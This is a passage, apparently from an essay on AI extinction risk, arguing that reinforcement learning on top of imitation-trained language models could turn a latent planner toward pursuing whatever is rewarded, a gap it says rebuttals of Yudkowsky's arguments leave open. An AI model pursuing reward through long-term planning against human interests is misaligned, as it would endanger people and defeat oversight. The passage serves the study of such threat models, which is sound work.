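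All these arguments concern systems trained only to imitate. Cohen and Hutter think that AI systems trained to be as competent as possible at long-term planning pose a much greater risk of extinction, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently. But current models combine imitation with further training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive base model. If predicting people had given the base model a planner, reinforcement learning could train the model to use that planner to pursue whatever is rewarded. The rebuttals of Yudkowsky's two arguments don't address this.
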